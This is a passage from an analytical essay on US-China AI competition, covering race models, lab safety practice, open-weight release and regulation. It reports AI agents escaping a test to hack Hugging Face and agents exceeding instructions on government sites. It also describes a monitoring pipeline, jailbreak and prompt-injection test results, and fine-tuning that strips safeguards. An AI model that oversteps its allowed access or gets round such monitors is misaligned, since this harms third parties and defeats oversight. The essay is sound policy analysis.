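Parity would almost certainly reduce the leader's slack, but it is much less certain to make the follower more careful. The experiment offers little support for the idea that followers gamble because they are behind. On balance, the models give more reason to worry about the leader, if it would have used its slack for safety. A company might instead use a lead to earn more money or get further ahead.

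A national lead also differs from a company's lead. American models fill the top of the rankings, so the leading company's closest competitor is also American. If only the distance to the closest competitor mattered, Chinese progress would make no difference to the leader until a Chinese developer overtook the second-best American one.

A distant rival can limit the leader's safety more than a close one if its enmity toward the leader is greater. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, but their reasoning also works if enmity varies. Each rival then limits the leader's safety to Δ/e, the rival's distance behind the leader divided by its enmity, and the lowest of these limits applies. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, which would allow a safety of 0.5. A Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9, which allows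 only 0.33, so the Chinese rival sets the limit. If it closed the gap to 0.1, the limit would fall to 0.11.

### Whether models of firms apply to states

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments differ from firms in ways that could make restraint easier or harder.

A government has more to lose in a catastrophe than a firm does. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their future profits, and the economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would count much of that harm, so it might slow down at a level of risk that a firm would accept.

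A government may also care more about winning. Tan assumes that the losing state gets almost nothing and could even lose its sovereignty, which would make it very tempting to go first. But if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI as a tool, Beijing may not see the contest this way. Each government's beliefs about the other's aims could then matter as much as the technology.

Each of these models also has only one level of competition, but a realistic model would need several companies in each country and a government above them. The American government could remove the domestic contest that drives most of the speed in Gan's model of labs by imposing a common rule on its own labs, but it cannot impose that rule on labs in China.

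In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the lead is a matter of luck, but a government can try to widen it with export controls. If the follower sees the controls as hostile, they could also increase enmity. Suppose they doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety would stay at 0.25 and the risk of disaster at 75%.

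## Safety practice in American and Chinese labs

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic predicts that Chinese and American developers in a neck-and-neck race will release models faster and skip prudent tests. This prediction resembles the theory of a leader with little slack. The record since January 2025 supports it only in part. American companies loosened some written commitments, citing their competitors, but they also slowed down several times in the months after Kimi K3 seemed to erase the American lead.

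Evidence about the prediction could come from:

- how long companies test a model before releasing it
- which safety evaluations they publish
- how many people and how much compute they assign to safety
- whether they tighten or loosen their written commitments.

All of these measures can mislead. A company may test for less time because it has automated its tests, or spend more on safety only because its models have become more dangerous. A company may also hurry a release because it is worried about an American competitor rather than a Chinese one.

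### After DeepSeek R1

When R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic already had policies that called for stronger safeguards on more dangerous models. Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it on X and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence of a Chinese model making an American company hurry, but it is hard to find a release that came out earlier as a result. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but Altman had promised it for about that date before R1 appeared.

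In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. The newspaper attributed the change to competitive pressure and named Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies, as OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient.

That month, OpenAI also gave itself more room to lower its standards. It added a line to its safety framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). This policy is close to what Anthropic predicted, though it applies to developers from any country.

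In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman's reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Some people online suspected that OpenAI really feared being outshone by Moonshot's newly released Kimi K2, but Gizmodo found no confirmation.

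In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. In its revised policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up "less safe". Chinese models were months behind at the time, so the companies best placed to overtake Anthropic during a pause were American.

### After Kimi K3

OpenAI halted or slowed its work three times between July and September 2026, while K3 was in the headlines.

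The July halt followed an accident in which AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while OpenAI was testing an internal research model with reduced safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises the company's investigation, which identified the research model as the main driver of the incident.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also built a new monitoring system:

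1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and reasoning.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

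The monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. If all of a developer's work carried that overhead, the same chips would do about 17% less. With effective compute at the frontier growing tenfold a year, this would set the developer back about one month, according to the earlier formula for lag. A company six months ahead could absorb that delay, but it could lose its lead if a competitor were only weeks behind.

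On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model, and slowed development until it had better safeguards. It paused training of its latest models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, in one case taking freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere online.

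These halts are evidence against a simple version of Anthropic's prediction, because OpenAI slowed down despite reports that China had caught up. But OpenAI was mainly worried about hacking, where K3 was far behind, so it may have had room to slow down without losing its lead in that area.

The accident also shows that a lead does not necessarily produce safety. American models were ahead of Chinese models at hacking, yet OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which its models used tools.

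### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

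Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from model building to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training ends before using any frontier-advancing model for research on improving future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay prevents a new model from immediately helping to build the next one and gives researchers time to study it.

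Amodei wants a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, to become a general rule. The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's progress by less than two weeks per model because its older models can keep doing research during it.

The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. Amodei called it "substantial" because American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese companies by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese company, and nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company.

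Even so, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic lost six weeks of work every year, it would still be progressing almost 1.8 times as fast as before.

The announcement came as Anthropic's relations with the AI safety community were getting worse. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

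OpenAI responded on the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. It suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance.

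OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. So OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that competition discourages caution, as Anthropic's prediction assumes, though both have acted against that pressure.

### American rivals and commercial motives

Most of the known pressure on American developers came from other American developers, which are closer to each other than to the Chinese companies and compete for the same customers, investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI slowed down in August.

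China matters more in the argument about how much to slow AI development. Amodei rejects stopping it partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he thinks there is room to slow down. If Chinese developers caught up, there would be less room for that, even if competition between American companies stayed the same.

Competition can also encourage safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its reputation attracts staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates name such practices partly to get hired. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he does not think raising other companies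 to that level justifies racing to build superintelligent AI.

Companies have commercial reasons to make their models reliable too. Semafor argues that "safety is the product", because OpenAI cannot survive by selling systems that misbehave. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day it announced its delay, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster. One day's share price is weak evidence, especially since rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption may also have raised it.

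Reliability and safety overlap only partly. Commey describes a private developer as maximising its profit minus χ times the harm its model causes, where χ is the share of that harm the developer bears. χ may be close to 1 when an agent deletes a customer's files, since the customer can leave or sue, but it could be near 0 when a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, unless the law makes the developer pay. Commercial pressure should therefore reduce everyday failures much more than rare disasters.

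Outside evaluators could make it harder for companies to cut corners unnoticed, and Anthropic has begun giving some of them access similar to an employee's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this will work without government enforcement. If the evaluators earn far less than the employees around them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. But if investors in Anthropic fund high salaries for them, the evaluators will not be independent.

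### What Chinese developers test and publish

In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, according to Anthropic. None had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies can test without publishing, but outsiders cannot check those tests.

Outside testing by CAISI found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, from May 2025. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow these instructions.

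An 8% rate does not make a model safe, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A company that runs a closed model can notice repeated attempts and close the account, but DeepSeek cannot do this to someone running its model on their own computer.

Newer Chinese models show a similar pattern. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than leading American models did. Neither Anthropic nor CAISI is neutral, so more independent tests would be useful, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%.

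Chinese developers have also made safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments that cover testing and safety teams.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing risks from frontier AI. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models must not cross, in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory tested leading models and found none had crossed a red line. This is serious safety work, but the framework does not bind the companies that build China's best models.

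Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in Chinese companies are worried about safety, but it thinks their companies' safety practice is still below the American level. Chinese law requires security assessments for public AI services that could sway public opinion, but Commey notes that the rules do not cover research or internal use.

Weaker Chinese safeguards do not show that a close race makes companies careless. DeepSeek's model did badly on CAISI's tests while China was clearly behind, and shortages of staff and chips could partly explain the poor results. Release timing does not show growing haste either. DeepSeek published R1's weights the day it announced the model, while Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing it. In 2025, OpenAI published its own open-weight model the same day it was announced, although it had held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264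 days in 2019.

The main danger from Chinese practice at parity is therefore that models with weak safeguards would be as capable as the best American ones if nothing else changed. This is a simpler danger than a race to the bottom.

### Safeguards when an equally good model is free to download

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Closed models can have the same weakness if their developers let customers train them further. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. OpenAI can at least screen the use of such a service or shut it down.

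American safeguards already hold back dangerous abilities for only a limited time. In July 2026 the institute found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

Safeguards on a closed model still work better against some attackers than others. Commey's model of release distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal or distill a model they cannot use, or build a substitute, while casual attackers mostly cannot. Defenders, such as people who maintain widely used software, need capable models to find and fix flaws.

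If members of a group find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, each has a 1 − e^(−λt) chance of having one after t years. With Commey's illustrative rates, a sophisticated attacker (λ = 0.95) has a 61% chance after one year, and a defender (λ = 0.70) has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights helps only those without a substitute, so it may help defenders more than sophisticated attackers. It also helps nearly every casual attacker.

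Commey compared four release policies on their total benefits and harms, first with one set of baseline assumptions and then with 2,048 other combinations:

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards, immediately | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% |
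| Open weights with minimal safeguards | −1.96 | 7% |

Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so the percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones. The ranking of the two open-weight policies is more informative. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards in either case, but the baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse while making defenders' work 13% less effective.

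Parity would hurt the policy of giving defenders a head start most. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, and reports that Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A head start works only if defenders put their fixes in place before attackers get an equivalent model. If defenders do so at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

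μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With μ = 2.5 and a one-year head start, the chance is 70% if attackers need about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and 38% if they need three months. If an equally capable model is already public, there is no head start.

Casual attackers would still face some obstacles. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, far more than an individual is likely to own, though other companies can host the model. Price would do little to deter them. The British institute estimated that a long simulated hacking run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on advertised prices. These estimates cover only running the models, so they don't show what a successful attack would cost.

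Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company completed the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the sensitive records private. If sophisticated attackers already had an equally good open-weight model, such refusals would hinder defenders without limiting what those attackers could do. Commey concludes that controlled access would then be worthwhile only if it prevented enough casual misuse or irreversible harm.

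An equally good open-weight model would not make a developer's protections against accidents any less useful. OpenAI needs to contain and monitor its own agents regardless of which models attackers can download from China.

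## Regulation in each country under competitive pressure

American safety laws bind American developers but mostly do not apply to Chinese ones. Many officials and companies have therefore argued that the United States should not impose strict AI rules while China is close behind.

### The argument against regulating in a close race

A safety law that delays American developers by a month would barely reduce a one-year lead over China but would eliminate a one-month lead. The law also prevents less misuse once an equally capable Chinese model is available. Even people who take the dangers seriously could therefore oppose a rule at parity that they would have supported when the lead was large.

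Americans were making this argument long before parity seemed close. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives many examples. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values". In January 2025 President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. A week later, after DeepSeek released R1, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". China's binding rules on generative AI had been in effect since August 2023. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

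Companies used the argument about competition with China against state laws in particular. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that such laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

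Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, replies that the argument depends on three assumptions: that rules slow developers down enough to matter, that extra speed produces a lasting lead, and that being first makes a country safer despite the new dangers. He rejects all three, and mainly argues that AI knowledge spreads within months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed accepts permanent risks for a temporary gain. If both countries do this, neither gets far ahead and both are less safe.

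Only some of these risks are permanent. A government that decides against a testing rule this year can adopt one next year, but it cannot recall a dangerous model whose weights are already public or undo a catastrophe.

### How much rules slow developers down

The most direct evidence on regulatory delays comes from China. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment. But 11 companies had approval within three weeks of the new rules taking effect, and approval later took only weeks for most leading Chinese models. A new American regulator might also cause its longest delays at the start, which would be a problem if the two countries were at parity then.

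Most of Abiri's other evidence comes from different industries. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that regulators can work faster with clear procedures and enough resources, but they don't show that regulation is faster than no regulation. Even a 9.9-month review would take longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. Abiri also acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites a banking law that cost American banks over $50 billion a year.

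The cost in time depends heavily on the kind of rule:

- Incident reports and audits take up staff time but need not delay a model at all.
- A 30-day test before each public release moves the whole release schedule back by 30 days. The loss does not grow with each model, because the developer can work on the next one during the test.
- A test before internal use costs more, because developers use their newest models for research.
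- A limit on how fast capabilities may grow slows development by design.

The competition argument is therefore weak against the first kind of rule and strongest against the last.

### What a few months' lead is worth

As evidence that leads are short, Abiri cites, among other things, the best American model's advantage on Arena, which shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Percentages of Elo ratings mean little, and the American lead grew again in the autumn of 2026. But most estimates of the lead in months are well under a year, which supports Abiri's conclusion.

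A head start of a few months probably matters little for the economy, because organisations adopt AI slowly. It matters more in hacking, where it can help defenders, but only if the developer restricts access to the model. A safety law might require that kind of precaution.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for Abiri's argument, because a few months could decide the race if the leader's advantage compounds. Chinese companies' record of catching up doesn't rule this out, because people did most of the research in those years. Someone who expects a compounding lead has good reason to worry about rules that delay development by months, but also has good reason to want some rules, because a developer would be handing its research over to systems that nobody fully understands.

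### The White House Accord

The first national response to the accidents of 2026 was voluntary. On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

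1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system and receives the auditors' reports.

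The accord created no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

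The accord also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

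These measures take the companies very little time, so fear of China is not a convincing reason to leave out penalties. A fine for failing to hire an auditor would not slow down a company that hired one.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

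| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference | Sponsors' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Prevent catastrophes and keep the United States the leader in AI (sponsor of the original version) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before any release | Developers are losing control of AI agents, and Congress failed to regulate social media |
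| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Recent accidents and expert warnings |

The FRONTIER Act emphasizes competition the most. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original version in July, said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). His version focused on the largest developers and aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of Representative Lori Trahan's revised version.

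In September, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were themselves "clamoring for regulation". He introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues think the act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the administration is stricter in practice than in its speeches about deregulation.

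In the announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The sponsors did not mention China, yet the competition argument threatens this bill more than any other. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

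### China's binding rules

China has no single AI law, but its binding rules for AI services predate the first serious federal AI bill in the United States. The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and pass a security assessment. The service must also uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

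A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. Companies need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and intellectual property theft. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

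Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Text, pictures, sound and video that could mislead people need a label that users can see or hear, and files need a hidden label in their metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users that the content is AI-generated.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no specific duties.

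China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to the concerns of American safety researchers. It covers the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control, but it is voluntary. A national standards committee published it in 2024 and revised it in 2025.

China's binding rules are strict about what chatbots tell the public but much weaker on catastrophic risks. They largely exclude research and internal use, so the rules for generative AI services would not cover an accident in China like OpenAI's in July, though ordinary laws against hacking would still apply.

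### Whether Beijing loosened its rules as its models improved

The clearest case of loosening came in July 2023, when China was far behind and its developers had no match for GPT-4. In the final Interim Measures, regulators dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its demand for accurate output. Abiri cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones.

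After R1 brought Chinese models closer to the frontier, Beijing added the labelling rules and the new article in the Cybersecurity Law. If competition led governments to relax their rules whenever a race got closer, Beijing would have relaxed its rules instead. A government that is far behind may feel more pressure to remove obstacles than one that is catching up.

But the pattern rests on only a few decisions, and the newer rules do little to slow the training of better models. The cabinet included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025, which suggests some reluctance to go further. Beijing does not debate such choices in public, so its reasons are hard to know. Concern about growth could explain the leniency of 2023 just as well as competition with the United States, and the Communist Party's wish to control information explains most of what stayed strict.

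### Has competition prevented regulation?

Competition with China has probably delayed and weakened federal regulation in the United States, but it does not seem to be the main reason Congress has passed no law.

The timing is evidence against the idea that a shrinking lead results in less regulation. The boldest attempts at deregulation came in early 2025. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. A week after the release, House members introduced the original FRONTIER Act and a separate bill to let the government shut down risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the second bill to OpenAI's accident. Chow found Washington debating three questions, which concerned access to American models,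 limits on Chinese ones, and exports. None was about dropping safety rules.

This is an imperfect test because lawmakers had been working on a version of the FRONTIER Act since at least June, before K3 came out. Also, the strictest bills appeared in November and December, after American models had pulled ahead again, so a more comfortable lead may have made them easier to propose.

Domestic politics explains much of the delay. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. A June draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups organised by ARI (2026) told senators not to trade strong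 state laws for weaker federal ones. This dispute would exist without competition from China, as would the general difficulty of passing technology laws, which Schiff illustrates with social media.

State laws are further evidence that competition with China is not the main explanation. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose more about safety, even though California is home to several of the companies that regulation would supposedly cause to fall behind Chinese competitors.

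Commercial interests matter too, and companies can present them as concern about China. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Even developers that ask for regulation may prefer a mild version. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, modelled on aviation safety. Four months later, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business interests had prevailed.

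Despite competition with China, US voters in a poll reported by Hashim and colleagues wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, and Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Requirements for audits and incident reports could well become law even if China catches up, because they take developers so little time. A limit on the pace of development would be much harder to pass at parity unless China accepted one too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that 17 senators have already asked Trump to seek a formal agreement.

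## Agreements and deterrence between near-equals

If China and the United States both agreed to slow down, neither would have to fear that safety work would make it lose the race. Supporters of such an agreement disagree about when Beijing would be most willing to sign one. Anthropic thinks the United States can negotiate best from a large lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in May 2026, when he said Beijing was interested in discussing AI guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Others draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles only once neither expected to win the arms race.

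### How the gap changes the bargain

Political scientists often analyse wars as failed bargains, an approach James Fearon set out in 1995, and the same reasoning applies to a technology race. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and racing lowers each country's expected payoff by 0.2, mainly by raising the risk of a catastrophe. If the United States wins with probability p, its expected payoff from racing is p − 0.2 and China's is 1 − p − 0.2.

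An agreement would instead give the United States a share s of the prize and China the remaining 1 − s. The United States does at least as well by signing if s is no less than p − 0.2, and China does if s is no more than p + 0.2.

| American chance of winning | American shares that both would accept | Would both accept equal shares? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% to 70% | Yes |
| 70% | 50% to 90% | Only just |
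| 90% | 70% to 100% | No |

Whatever the size of the gap, some agreement is better for both countries than racing, because both avoid the losses a race would bring. A larger lead shifts the range of terms both would accept in the leader's favour. Anthropic's argument is therefore sound as a claim about the terms a leader can get, and its paper describes a lead as a prerequisite for "favorable terms". But equal limits, such as the same cap on compute, require something close to parity, because a country with a 90% chance of winning the race would give up too much by accepting them.

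The two countries also have to agree roughly on the odds of winning. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, each will demand at least 55% of the prize, and no division can satisfy both. Such overconfidence is a danger near parity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. If accidents convinced both governments that racing costs 0.3, each would settle for 45%, and an agreement would be possible even though both were still overconfident.

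How each country expects the gap to change may matter more than its present size. A follower that expects to catch up within a year can get better terms by waiting. A leader that expects its advantage to keep growing has the same reason to wait, and may break an agreement it has already signed. Both are more likely to sign if they expect the gap to stay about the same, whether it is large or small.

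China may also want superintelligence less than the United States does. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race for it, which fits Chan's view that Beijing wants AI mainly as a tool. If they are right, China would give up little by accepting a limit on the most advanced systems, and the United States could get an agreement without an overwhelming lead.

### Arms control at nuclear parity

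In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both superpowers freeze their strategic missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders refused. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States.

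The talks led to two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 launchers on land and the United States kept 1,054, but the United States had more bombers and was already fitting several warheads to each missile.

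This sequence supports the view that parity comes before agreement. Moscow refused a freeze that would have locked in its inferiority and accepted one when it had caught up. But in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), John Maurer argues that the Nixon administration used SALT to limit the Soviet build-up in numbers while the United States kept competing in technology, where it was stronger. James Cameron emphasises domestic politics in *The Double Game* (2018), arguing that Nixon would have preferred nuclear superiority but Congress was reluctant to pay for it.

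The ABM Treaty gives some support to Anthropic's view. American radars and computers were better than Soviet ones, so Moscow had good reason to prevent a race in missile defence. Nixon's missile defence programme survived a tied Senate vote in 1969, and he then used it as a bargaining chip. The United States seems to have got the treaty because it had rough parity overall and a lead in the technology under discussion.

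Governments can also agree on useful measures while one side is far ahead. In 1963, with the Soviet Union well behind, the superpowers set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Neither agreement required the weaker side to accept a permanently smaller arsenal.

The interim agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on to put more warheads on each missile. A cap on chips would leave a similar loophole for better algorithms. If better algorithms tripled what a chip can do each year, effective compute would grow ninefold in two years under a fixed cap. To stop that growth, the cap would have to shrink by two thirds every year.

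### Where the nuclear comparison fails

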